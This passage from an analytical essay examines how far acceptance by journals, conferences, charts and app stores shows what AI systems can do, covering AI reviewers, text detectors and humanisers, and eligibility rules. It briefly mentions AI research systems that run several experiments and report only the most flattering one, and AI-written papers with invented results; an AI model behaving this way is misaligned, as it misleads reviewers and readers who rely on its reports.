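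Nobody has sent the same papers to two committees since submissions reached their present level, so there is no direct measurement of how much less careful reviewers have become. We can be more confident that acceptance becomes weaker evidence of quality when a smaller share of submissions is sound, because that follows from arithmetic. This matters most when readers know nothing about a paper except that it was accepted. A flood of weak papers by strangers is much less reason to doubt a paper from a laboratory whose work is usually sound.

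### Polished papers and the TMLR interviews

Ma points out that editors can no longer rely on the effort of writing to keep weak papers out. ICLR's organisers write that AI systems can now produce "paper-shaped objects" for people who don't know the field and can't check any of the main claims.

Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), a journal run by volunteers, tested whether its authors understood what they had submitted. Nihar Shah, one of its editors-in-chief, picked ten papers in August 2026 that the journal was about to desk-reject, and asked the authors to talk to him first. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet, gives the results:

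| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| Author withdrew the paper | 1 |
| Author was too busy to talk | 1 |
| Author arranged a call and didn't appear | 1 |
| Author couldn't answer basic questions | 3 |
| Author explained the main idea but struggled with technical details | 3 |
| Author answered everything | 1 |

The basic questions included what problem the paper addressed and what its symbols meant. Three authors failed them. Two seemed to have almost no understanding of their own papers, and the third couldn't find where the text supported key results claimed in the abstract. Two authors later sent written answers, which Pangram's detector rated as entirely AI-generated.

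Shah rejected all ten papers. The author who had answered every question had made a serious error in one of the main claims, and admitted it when Shah pointed it out. TMLR invited only this author to correct the paper and resubmit. An interview can show that an author understands a paper, but someone still has to check whether the paper is right.

The trial shows that a person can now submit a complete research paper without understanding it. It doesn't show how many people do, because Shah chose the papers informally from a group that editors already considered bad. The papers' appearance had not fooled those editors. Shah said the interviews made him more confident in the journal's desk rejections, which had risen from about 6 per cent of submissions in 2023 to about 53 per cent.

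Good presentation can still help a paper. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o score finance papers presented at conferences in 2024, and the ones it rated clearer were more likely to appear in a leading journal within two years. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that AI reviewers raised their scores by 0.45 points on average after another AI rewrote a paper without improving its science. Clarity is now much weaker evidence of careful work than it used to be.

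Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers, so editors couldn't interview every author this way. His research group has developed an automated test called greCAPTCHA, which writes questions about a paper for its author to answer under supervision. In a trial with 31 researchers, it usually gave them higher scores on their own papers than on unfamiliar ones. Even at its best, it misjudged about 20 per cent of cases, and participants complained of rigid marking.

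TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) announces that the journal will use the system on some submissions from January 2027. The journal will also expect projects to be "much more ambitious than one or two years ago", because AI lets people do more with the same effort. A flood of submissions can unintentionally lower the bar at a conference with a fixed acceptance rate, but TMLR is raising its bar deliberately. A paper accepted there in 2027 may therefore have met a higher standard than one accepted in 2025, and an AI system whose papers improved between those years could still have the same share accepted.

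### Reviews written by AI

AI now does some of the judging too. At ICLR 2026, Pangram's detector labelled 15,899 of 75,800 reviews (21 per cent) as fully AI-generated. Baumann and colleagues report that at least 8,015 papers, or 41 per cent of those under review, had both a human and an AI review. ICLR allowed reviewers to write with language models, so these reviews did not necessarily break its rules.

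Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML caught 398 reviewers breaking its rules on language models. All 398 had also submitted to the conference, and ICML rejected the 497 papers connected with them, about 2 per cent of all submissions. These rejections penalised the reviewers' conduct, so they are not evidence about the papers themselves.

AI reviews often resemble one another. Baumann and colleagues ran AI reviewers on 60 ICLR papers and found that their scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The AI reviewers also gave higher scores, with averages of 6.1 for those built on Claude and 7.3 for those built on GPT, compared with 4.3 for human reviewers. The Claude reviewer used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of more than a fifth of the papers. No comparable phrase appeared in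 even 1 per cent of ICLR's actual reviews.

This similarity makes a second opinion less useful. If two reviewers each miss a certain flaw half the time and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 25 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, that rises to 50 per cent, and the second review adds nothing.

Baumann and colleagues also tested how well the real ICLR reviews matched the conference's decisions. In random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82 per cent of the time and the higher average AI score 71 per cent of the time. The comparison probably favours people, because the chairs used the human scores to make those decisions and may have discounted reviews that looked AI-written. Most papers also had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of several scores is usually more reliable than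 one score.

### What AI reviewers catch and miss

AAAI's 2026 conference openly gave an official AI review to each of the 22,977 main-track papers that entered full review, for less than a dollar per paper. The AI system checked each paper in stages, ran code to test its mathematics, searched for related work and then criticised its own draft review. The AI review was in addition to at least two human reviews and contained no score or recommendation.

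Biswas and colleagues, who were among the organisers, collected 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, with a difference of 0.67 points for identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. About 47 per cent of committee members agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49 per cent agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

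The survey was voluntary and measured opinions of the reviews without checking the reviews against known errors. Authors were more favourable than committee members, perhaps because an AI review without a score couldn't directly get their paper rejected. Still, the system gave every paper a technical check that few reviewers have time for, so acceptance at AAAI may now be better evidence of correctness. The improvement is probably small, because only 13.8 per cent of committee members said an AI review had changed their view of a paper.

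In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature and related journals. A criticism had to be correct, significant and well supported to count fully. By that standard, a reviewer built on GPT-5.2 scored 60 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned.

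The study's design helped the AI reviewers by limiting them to five criticisms per paper. The human reviewers made about nine on average, which left them more room for minor points. All 82 papers were later published, so the study doesn't show whether AI reviewers can recognise a paper that should be rejected.

Kim and colleagues also found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21 per cent of their criticisms, compared with 3 per cent for pairs of people. The AI reviewers had 16 recurring weaknesses that the human reviewers did not share, such as limited knowledge of a subfield's methods and losing track of material spread over several files. A conference that replaced three people with three AI reviewers might get better individual criticisms but a narrower range of them.

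Planting errors in papers gives a firmer count of what reviewers miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, inserted 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model again didn't find more errors, but adding different systems did, so the systems miss partly different errors.

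The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one case, Litvak deleted a statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. This could be a serious weakness in judging AI-written papers, because some AI research systems run several experiments and report the most flattering one. A reviewer that doesn't notice missing information would be unlikely to flag the unreported experiments.

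Litvak did not count false alarms. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper, and about seven of them matched a planted error. Some of the others may have identified real flaws in the original papers, but an editor would have to read all 51 to find out. No human reviewers took the test either, so we can't tell whether a person would score higher or lower than 71 out of 100.

AI reviewers appear weakest at judging whether a result matters. In the finance study by Lu and colleagues, papers that GPT-4o scored one standard deviation higher overall were 44 per cent more likely to appear in a top-three journal. Its scores for correctness and clarity predicted publication, but its scores for originality and significance did not. GPT-5's scores showed the same split between correctness and importance. However, only about 18 of the 276 papers reached those journals, so the study could easily have missed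 a weak relationship.

Verma and his colleagues asked six OpenAI models to review 137 papers from the 2017 ACL meeting, which had accepted less than a quarter of its submissions. Four models accepted nearly all the papers, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds. Acceptance by a reviewer that accepts everything is no evidence of a paper's quality, however good the reviewer's comments are. The researchers hadn't given the models a target acceptance rate. A conference could correct for the leniency by ranking the papers and taking the best, but only if the ranking were good.

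Newer models have since overtaken the ones used in all these tests, but the results still suggest that AI reviews are more useful as an extra technical check than as a replacement for human reviewers. An acceptance based mainly on AI reviews should count as weaker evidence, especially if the author could have run the same model on the paper beforehand and fixed whatever it flagged.

### Good work that waits or never gets a reading

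Floods of submissions can also make acceptance understate what people and AI systems can do. When gatekeepers run out of time, they reject some good work after a quick look and leave more of it waiting.

Reiter (2026), in *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, argues that incentives in science usually favour the number of papers over their quality. This leads to a flood of weak submissions, which makes desk rejection more necessary. But an editor with little time for each paper may mistake an unfamiliar approach for a bad one. If an AI system's best work were also its strangest, this screening would tend to remove it.

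Limits on submissions can be even less sensitive to quality. In 2025, several large conferences capped the number of papers per author and rejected the excess in order of submission number, so an author's best paper could be rejected unread (Li, Song and Zhang, 2025, *Accept More, Reject Less*). Using 11 years of ICLR data, Li, Song and Zhang found that choosing more carefully which papers to remove could avoid up to 19 per cent of such rejections.

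In October 2026, ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for ACL, began limiting submissions to the number its reviewers can take on. It guarantees a review only if a qualified person vouches that the paper is ready and agrees to do reviewing work in return. This should keep reviewers from being overwhelmed and remove some weak papers. It could also exclude good papers by people who don't know anyone qualified to vouch for their work, and an acceptance rate based on the remaining papers wouldn't be comparable with earlier rates.

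ICLR's organisers mention junior researchers who are resubmitting a backlog of high-quality work because earlier reviews were poor. Each resubmission adds to the next conference's pool, so hurried reviewing can increase the number of papers to review.

A longer wait doesn't necessarily mean a more careful reading. Robertson's *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?* compares decisions on several thousand papers. TMLR rejected 26.9 per cent of those that waited 15 to 35 days and 30.5 per cent of those that waited 75 to 100. Robertson concludes that the extra time was simply delay.

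Backlogs make a count of acceptances especially misleading. If an AI system sends a software project 100 correct bug reports a week and the maintainers can handle only 40, they will accept 40 per cent of them. If the system sends 200 instead, the maintainers will still accept 40 a week, and the acceptance rate will fall to 20 per cent even though the system is finding twice as many bugs.

Something similar may be happening with the security flaws that Anthropic's AI has found. Anthropic publishes a ledger of these flaws, which the security firm VulnCheck reviewed critically. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, so only about 4 per cent of the total were marked as fixed.

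Until maintainers have examined the 4,866, the number of fixes mostly reflects how much repair work people have had time to do. It doesn't measure the AI's accuracy, because a real flaw may still be unrepaired. The maintainers of curl found that nearly everything Anthropic's scanner sent them was a real fault, though usually not a security risk. The same could be true of many of the 4,866, or a large share could be wrong.

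## How do detectors, labels and eligibility rules distort the record?

We know about nearly all the AI-made works described so far because a company announced them, an author admitted using AI or someone else noticed. Sakana AI announced its workshop paper, Rie Kudan told reporters about the ChatGPT text in her prizewinning novel, and suspicious readers started the inquiry that ended with Hachette withdrawing *Shy Girl*. If none of these things happens, an AI-made work counts as a human success.

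Suppose a magazine publishes 1,000 stories, 100 of them written by AI. Readers identify 20 of the 100 as AI-written, and the magazine withdraws 15 of those. An outsider would now count five of the remaining stories as AI-written and 980 as human, although AI wrote 80 of the 980. The outsider also can't work out AI's acceptance rate without knowing how many AI-written stories were submitted. If there were 400, the rate would be 25 per cent, but the people who submitted the 300 rejected stories have no reason to reveal that AI wrote them.

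The known cases also differ from the hidden ones. Companies announce their best results, so announced cases tend to be better than a system's usual work. Discovered cases are probably worse than average, because stock phrases and careless mistakes make people suspicious. An AI-written novel that reads like a good human one is unlikely to be on any list of known cases.

Undisclosed AI use is common in at least some fields, including American newspapers (*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, 2025). How much stays hidden depends on how well people and software can recognise AI work.

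### Can people tell?

In October 2025 the polling firm Ipsos played three music clips to 9,000 people in eight countries for a Deezer survey. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three were rock. AI had generated two of them, and the third came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Wendel reports Deezer's announcement that 97 per cent of people couldn't tell the difference.

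Only 3 per cent of listeners succeeded, which is worse than guessing. If success meant labelling all three clips correctly, one in eight listeners would succeed by guessing, or one in three if they knew that exactly one clip was human. Many listeners may therefore have shared the same wrong impression, perhaps because a 55-year-old recording sounded odd to them. The score may also be low because "don't know" counted as a failure. The survey is good evidence that these two AI clips could pass for human music, but three clips of one genre are too few to show how often people recognise AI music in general.

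Experience makes a large difference in recognising AI text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid people to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half by journalists and half by AI on the same topics. Four readers who rarely used chatbots, or never used them for writing, recognised 57 per cent of the AI articles but also called 52 per cent of the human ones AI. They rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 despite doing barely better than chance. They treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and wrongly expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than a machine.

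Five readers who often used chatbots for writing recognised 93 per cent of AI articles and mistook about 4 per cent of human articles for AI. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles they judged over five rounds. Individual readers were less dependable. One recognised only 17 per cent of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none when the model wrote in a style meant to sound more human. The AI articles came from 2024 models, and articles from newer models may be harder to spot.

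An editor who rarely uses chatbots is therefore probably judging blind, even if nobody planned it. This helps in measuring what a system can do, because the editor can't mark the text down for being AI-written. But it also means that nobody will record an accepted piece as an AI success.

### How accurate are detectors?

An AI detector is software that estimates whether AI made a text, image or recording. It can miss AI work, and it can produce false positives by labeling human work as AI-made.

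Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested Pangram and two other commercial text detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, on 1,992 human passages written before 2020 and on AI imitations of them. False positives were rarer in longer texts:

| Human text | Average length | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts | 967 words | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
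| News articles | 460 words | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 words | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Passages under 50 words | not given | 0–2.5% | 0–3.3% | not tested |

These figures make the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because Jabarian and Imas set each detector's cut-off score to the value that worked best on the same texts. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested detectors at their default settings on 495 passages of about 500 words, all written before 2022 by well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, including 10 per cent of the fiction passages.

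Epoch AI also had three leading models write passages, either from a prompt of a few words or in the style of a particular author after reading five samples of that author's work. The detectors caught almost all of the passages written from short prompts but missed between 10 and 18 per cent of the imitations. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, and Pangram missed 48 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's scientific imitations.

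Editing causes more trouble. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, collected 642 abstracts of published papers and had an AI model polish each one. They also ran the AI versions through a "humaniser", a tool that rewrites text to get past detectors. The table combines their results with Epoch AI's:

| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero | Test |
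|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages from before 2022 | 0% | 0% | Epoch AI |
| AI text from a short prompt | 100% | 99% | Epoch AI |
| AI imitation of an author | 90% | 89% | Epoch AI |
| AI imitation of a scientist | 75% | 76% | Epoch AI |
| Abstract from 2013–15, polished by AI | 64% | 38% | Karr and colleagues |
| AI versions of abstracts after a humaniser | under 4% | about 4% | Karr and colleagues |

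An honest author who has AI polish an abstract is thus far more likely to get flagged than a dishonest one who has AI write it and then uses a humaniser. The polishing was fairly heavy, though, because Karr and colleagues told the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which is much more than correcting grammar. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that Pangram labelled about 75 per cent of AI-polished peer reviews as human, while GPTZero labelled only about 10 per cent as human. How a detector treats edited text evidently depends on the detector and on how much the AI changed.

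Humanisers don't always work. Jabarian and Imas found in 2025 that Pangram still caught nearly all long AI passages after the humaniser StealthGPT had rewritten them, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories. This result and that of Karr and colleagues could both be right, since Karr and colleagues used a different humaniser, Undetectable AI, on shorter texts a year later, and the makers of detectors and humanisers keep adjusting to each other.

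Detectors also disagree. In the newspaper study, GPTZero and Pangram gave different verdicts on 118 of 1,000 articles. Pangram had labelled half of the 1,000 as AI-generated, but GPTZero labelled only 402, even with its "mixed" verdicts counted as AI. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero rarely labelled a human essay "AI", but its false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts.

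Some detectors are unreliable. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, ran ten human-written articles from its website through several detectors. Pangram scored all ten at 0 per cent AI, but another tool gave 100 per cent to a 2021 notice congratulating Louise Erdrich on her Pulitzer Prize.

Even a small error rate affects many people when the pool is large. A detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of human work will flag 200 of 20,000 human papers. If the pool also contains 1,000 AI-written papers and the detector catches 90 per cent of them, it flags 1,100 papers, of which 18 per cent are human. With only 100 AI-written papers, it flags 290, of which 69 per cent are human. A flag is therefore much weaker evidence against an author in a field where few people use AI.

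Pangram's own audits put its false-positive rate at about one in 10,000, which would mean about two of the 20,000 papers were wrongly flagged. Epoch AI found no false positives in 495 passages, but that sample is too small to confirm such a low rate. The result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6 per cent, or 120 papers.

### The NeurIPS position papers

In 2026 NeurIPS, a large conference, rejected papers from its position-paper track mainly because of a detector's scores. Position papers argue for a view instead of reporting new results. The track's rules that year required people to write the papers themselves and limited AI to copy-editing and similar small changes. According to the organisers' own account (NeurIPS, 2026), they rejected 178 of 969 submissions (18.4 per cent) without review for breaking these rules, and required proof that another 123 (12.7 per cent) had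 followed them.

Pangram normally judges passages of 250 to 350 words. With that setting, it labelled every passage as AI-generated in 28 per cent of the submissions. The organisers worried that a few AI-written sentences might get a whole passage flagged, so they switched to passages of about 100 words. Only 2 per cent of the papers then had every passage flagged. They based their decisions on the share of flagged passages and on other evidence:

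| Share of passages flagged | Other evidence | Papers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None needed | 77 | Rejected |
| At least 80% | An author had another rejected paper, or had sent in several solo papers | 79 | Rejected |
| At least 50% | The authors said they hadn't used AI, or didn't say | 22 | Rejected |
| 80–90% | None | 123 | Asked for proof |

As proof, the organisers wanted the paper's version history from before and after AI edited it. Authors had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked the result.

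The organisers argued that AI text "is often slick" but can stray from what the author meant, and that submitting it leaves reviewers to check it. They acknowledged that some authors use AI responsibly, but said readers often can't tell which ones do. They also ran several checks before acting. In one, none of 159 papers accepted in 2022 by FAccT, a conference on the social effects of computing, had half or more of its passages flagged. It therefore seems unlikely that many of the 178 papers were free of AI text.

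There is less evidence on edited papers. The organisers had an AI edit passages from ten human-written papers, and Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits. With only ten papers, though, the true flagging rate could be as high as about 26 per cent, and Karr and colleagues found a much higher rate when the polishing was heavier. Some of the rejected authors could have written a full draft and then had AI rephrase all of it, which would probably still have broken the rule, even though the ideas were their own.

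*When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (Jessica, 2026), a post on a statistics blog, uses invented numbers to show how often a flagged author has left the thinking to AI. Suppose 40 per cent of authors do their own thinking and writing, 40 per cent leave most of the thinking and writing to AI, and 20 per cent have their own ideas but get AI to write them up. The detector flags nearly everyone in the last two groups and almost nobody in the first, so about 40 of every 60 flagged authors, or two thirds, left the thinking to AI.

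Whether to reject the paper then depends on the cost of each mistake. Jessica assumes that rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as letting an unacceptable one through. If *P* is the chance that the author left the thinking to AI, rejection is the better choice when:

*P × 1 > (1 − P) × 2, that is, when P > 2/3*

These numbers put the decision exactly on the borderline. If the share of authors who use AI to word their own ideas rises from 20 to 25 per cent, and the share who do everything themselves falls by the same amount, *P* falls to 62 per cent and the organisers shouldn't reject a paper on the flag alone. Jessica admits not knowing the real shares and suggests that conference organisers may have estimates, but still thinks the flood of questionable AI-written papers is a bigger threat now than discouraging people from writing with AI.

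One reader replied that it doesn't matter who wrote a paper if it is convincing and makes a real contribution. That may be a good principle for a venue that can assess every submission carefully, but NeurIPS adopted its rule partly because reviewers have limited time. Either way, the 178 rejections are no evidence about what AI can write, because the organisers turned the papers down before reviewers assessed their arguments and would have rejected an excellent one too.

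### Estimating the hidden share

Running a detector on everything a venue has accepted might seem to solve the selection problem, because it doesn't rely on anyone confessing. The share of works it flags comes from two sources:

*flagged share = AI share × catch rate + human share × false-positive rate*

Since the human share is 1 minus the AI share, we can rearrange this to estimate how much of the work is AI-written:

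*AI share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (catch rate − false-positive rate)*

NeurIPS mentions that Pangram labelled only about 1 per cent of the papers accepted by ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. Suppose the false-positive rate is 0.1 per cent. If Pangram catches 75 per cent of AI-written papers, as it did with Epoch AI's imitations of scientists, the true share is about 1.2 per cent. If every AI-written paper went through a humaniser and Pangram caught only 4 per cent of them, the true share would be about 23 per cent. The second assumption is surely too extreme, but the estimate depends heavily on how hard people try to hide their use of AI.

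Many published papers with AI wording appear to have passed peer review without anyone recording them as such. Among the original abstracts collected by Karr and colleagues, Pangram flagged none from 2013–15 but 15 per cent from 2023–25 (27 per cent in theology and 2 per cent in chemistry). AI use is the most likely explanation for most of the rise. However, both detectors tend to give higher scores to prose with many long academic words, so style may explain part of the difference between fields. A flag also doesn't show whether AI wrote an abstract or only polished it.

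### What disclosure changes

People may judge the same work differently once they know that AI made it. One of the GitHub projects merged code deletions from people but left identical deletions from a bot account pending. A July 2026 survey by the data company Luminate found that 38 per cent of Americans were less interested in songs made with generative AI and 28 per cent were more interested, according to Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026). But people's listening may not match their survey answers. Josh Fawaz's cover of "Like a Prayer" kept most of its audience after he added the AI credits.

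A researcher can measure the effect of a label by giving the same story to two groups of readers and telling only one group that AI wrote it. Suppose 60 per cent of the uninformed readers want to read on, compared with 45 per cent of the informed ones. Because both groups read the same story, the 15-point difference reflects how readers responded to the label. The 60 per cent is the better measure of the system's writing, though the 45 per cent is a better guide to how an openly AI-written story would do with the public.

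When AI authorship isn't disclosed, acceptance can also rest on a false belief that matters. A reader may value a memoir of an illness because someone lived through it, and would feel cheated to learn that nobody had. A reviewer usually assumes that a paper's authors ran the experiments it describes, but this was often untrue of the AI-written papers in ResearchArena. If a reviewer learns that AI wrote a paper, asks for the logs and rejects the paper because the results were invented, that rejection is good evidence about the system.

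In other cases, rejection after disclosure has nothing to do with quality. AlphaPolis dropped its prizewinning AI novel because of new rules, so the judges' and readers' earlier verdict is still just as strong as evidence.

### New rules for the music charts

In the summer of 2026 the music industry began to exclude some AI recordings from official charts. Eleven record companies, including the three largest, proposed common principles at the end of July. As Houghton (2026), in *Majors and Indies Unite for Global AI Music Chart Standards*, explains, a recording made with generative AI should qualify for a chart only if it meets all of these conditions:

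- The AI service is legal and properly licensed.
- The track is substantially human-made.
- Nobody has manipulated its streams.

The International Federation of the Phonographic Industry (IFPI), which represents the recording industry worldwide, backed the principles. Hypebot reports that IFPI began applying them on 30 July to the charts it manages in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia.

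ARIA followed in Australia, announcing on 25 August that wholly AI-generated tracks would no longer be eligible, starting with the charts dated 31 August, according to Stereogum's *Australia Bans AI-Generated Songs From Music Charts* (2026). Recordings that use AI in a supporting role can still chart, and the new code allows appeals against exclusion.

The rule excludes more than wholly AI-generated tracks. McGuirk quotes a requirement that "humans wrote the song and performed the lead vocal and the primary instruments". The "Like a Prayer" cover seems to fail this test because it has AI vocals, although people wrote the song and Fawaz produced the recording. The cover had spent 16 weeks in the Australian top 20 by the day of the announcement. The MEOMURU ballad that led South Korea's main chart would presumably fail too.

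The reasons for these rules are unrelated to the quality of AI music. ARIA's chief executive, Annabelle Herd, said she wanted to "promote the human nature of artistry" and argued that rewarding unlicensed AI output would undermine the recorded music ARIA represents. Many record companies object to AI services that trained on their artists' recordings without permission. The condition on streams is meant to prevent fraud, and it should make chart positions better evidence of a real audience, because a song can no longer qualify with plays from automated accounts, at least when those plays are detected. The licensing condition doesn't improve that evidence, because listeners can't hear whether a company had permission to use its training data.

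After a rule like this takes effect, a fall in the number of AI songs on a chart doesn't show that they have become less popular. If a top 100 includes five AI songs in August and none in September, people may still be playing all five as often as before, and the five songs that replaced them may not have gained any listeners. A chart that leaves out some of what people play measures consumption less completely, although Herd said the charts would remain "a transparent measurement of the music Australia consumes". To learn whether AI music was becoming more or less popular, we would also need the streaming figures for the excluded songs.

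The rules also give people a reason to hide their use of AI. Under a labelling scheme that industry groups announced on 10 July, a track is labelled "AI" in capitals if a model produced the lead vocal, a key instrumental part or the whole recording, and "ai" in lowercase if people performed it and a model contributed something else. Houghton reports that a track classed as AI-generated is automatically disqualified. An artist who declares AI vocals therefore gives up any chance of charting, while one who doesn't declare them may still chart. Billboard already uses Deezer's detector to identify AI tracks, but the detector could miss a song that is only partly AI-made.

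Songwriting is even harder to check. In the Hypebot article, Steve Canfield of the company Song Cage points out that an AI-generated performance leaves traces in the sound, but no test can show who wrote a chord progression or a second verse. The July labels don't cover lyrics or composition.

In January 2026, IFPI Sweden barred a song by the AI artist Jacub from the national chart because it was mainly AI-generated. The team behind the song replied that human songwriters and producers had guided the work, but the chart's compilers had no reliable way to check this. For the same reason, a song written by AI can reach number one as a human hit if a person sings it and doesn't mention the AI.

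## How should a claim of acceptance be judged, and what would be better evidence?

When a company or newspaper announces that people have accepted an AI's work, seven questions help to show what the acceptance is worth:

1. What did the judge check?
2. What share of the submission pool got in, and what else was in the pool?
3. How many attempts did the developer make, including drafts that nobody submitted?
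4. What did people do? Choosing the best output, checking results and answering reviewers matter more than formatting.
5. Did the judge know that AI had made the work?
6. Was the audience real? Bulk purchases, automated accounts and AI reviewers can all look like human approval.
7. What happened afterwards? A result that others reproduce, or a song that people still play a year later, has passed a harder test than the original one.

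The table below applies them to the AI Scientist-v2's workshop paper, the MEOMURU ballad that led South Korea's main chart, and an iPhone app. CRUX, a project that tests AI agents on long, realistic tasks, had an agent build the simple app and publish it in Apple's store. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* points out that this involves many steps besides writing code. Building and submitting the app cost about $25, according to 4o4 AI's summary of the experiment, *Open world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*.

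| | Paper | Song | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge checked | The text, not the code | Whether the song was worth playing | Apple's rules, and whether the app ran |
| Share let in | About 70% | One song at number one | Unknown |
| Attempts | 3 submissions from 37 write-ups | Unknown number of discarded versions | One app reported |
| Human work | Choosing ideas, experiments and drafts | Lyrics, editing and pronunciation | Setting the task; the agent built and published the app |
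| Did the judge know? | Reviewers knew that some papers were AI-written, but not which | Some listeners probably did | Apparently not, since the team told Apple later |
| Real audience? | Yes | Probably | Apple's review; public use unknown |
| Afterwards | The team found a serious error in the code | Over a week at number one | Still in the store when the team published its results |

The paper has the most complete record, but that record supports only a modest claim. The song's record has a large gap, because nobody outside the project knows how many versions the producers threw away. That doesn't matter much for the claim that two experienced songwriters made a hit with AI, but it matters a lot for judging whether the same method would work again.

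Apple's approval of the app is unusually good evidence because the experiment was about getting an app published, which requires Apple's approval. It would be poor evidence that the app was useful. The low cost worried the CRUX team, which warned that app stores might soon receive thousands of apps from agents.

If an answer is missing, readers should try more than one plausible value instead of assuming the most flattering one. Undisclosed attempts, for instance, push the likelihood ratio towards 1, at which an acceptance provides no evidence. Readers should ask the same questions about rejections, since an eligibility rule can exclude excellent work.

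### A sound acceptance test

Developers could answer most of these questions in advance by planning a proper test. Suppose a company wants to compare its system's papers with those of human researchers at a selective conference. It should first get the organisers' consent, as the AI Scientist-v2's team did, and agree on what will happen to accepted papers. Then it should publish a rule that determines every submission, such as "the first paper the system finishes on each of these topics", so that nobody can quietly pick the best of 50 drafts.

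The rule should also cover human help. 4o4 AI reports that the CRUX team recommends stating beforehand what kinds of intervention are allowed and how much, then releasing the agent's full logs with an analysis of what it did. The company should also report the cost, including the hours its staff spent checking the work, because a computing bill of $9 would understate the cost of a paper that also took 40 hours of a researcher's time.

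The human papers need to match the AI papers in topic and amount of revision. Comparing an AI's first draft with a paper that a research group has rewritten after two rejections would be unfair to the AI. Reviewers shouldn't know which papers are AI-written, and the organisers could ask them to guess afterwards to check whether the blinding worked.

Two independent panels should judge each paper, because one panel's decision depends heavily on which reviewers are on it. Someone should also follow the accepted work for about a year. For papers, that could mean rerunning the code of a random sample from each group. For songs, it could mean measuring the share of listeners who return after a month, and for apps, the share of users who still open them.

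How many papers such a test needs depends on how small a difference it has to detect. If the true acceptance rates are *p₁* and *p₂*, a standard approximation is:

*papers in each group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. A 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when there is none contributes 1.96, and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real one contributes 0.84. The square of their sum is about 7.85. For rates of 20 and 30 per cent, the term in square brackets is 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37, and the squared difference is 0.01. The test therefore needs about 290 AI papers and 290 human ones.

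With only 30 papers of each kind, the company would have roughly a one in seven chance of detecting the difference. A larger gap is much easier to detect, and about 20 papers of each kind would be enough to tell a 20 per cent acceptance rate from a 60 per cent one. If the company skipped the human papers and compared its system with a known acceptance rate of 20 per cent, it would need about 140 AI papers to detect the smaller difference. However, those papers might differ from the rest of the pool in topic or polish.

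Having a second panel judge each paper would reduce the number of papers needed, but not the amount of reviewing. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the two committees' decisions had a correlation of about 0.35. If the correlation were the same here, averaging two decisions per paper would cut the number needed in each group from 290 to about 195. With three reviews per panel and three hours per review, the reviewing would take about 7,000 hours. The AI papers might cost less than $2,000 at the price per paper in ResearchArena.

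The test would take a lot of volunteers' time, but a large conference could manage it. NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two committees in 2021, and the human-written half of the test could be papers that people were submitting anyway. The papers would have to cover varied topics, because 195 papers on one narrow subject could all succeed or fail together.

### Shadow evaluations

A smaller test can still be informative if the judges know far more about each work. Kirgis and colleagues tried this in August 2026 with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an AI agent the central research questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. The agent couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

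One question was whether a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, can be measured and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data, such as medical records, has become less accurate on new cases. The second paper is known as TabPFN, after one of the models it studies.

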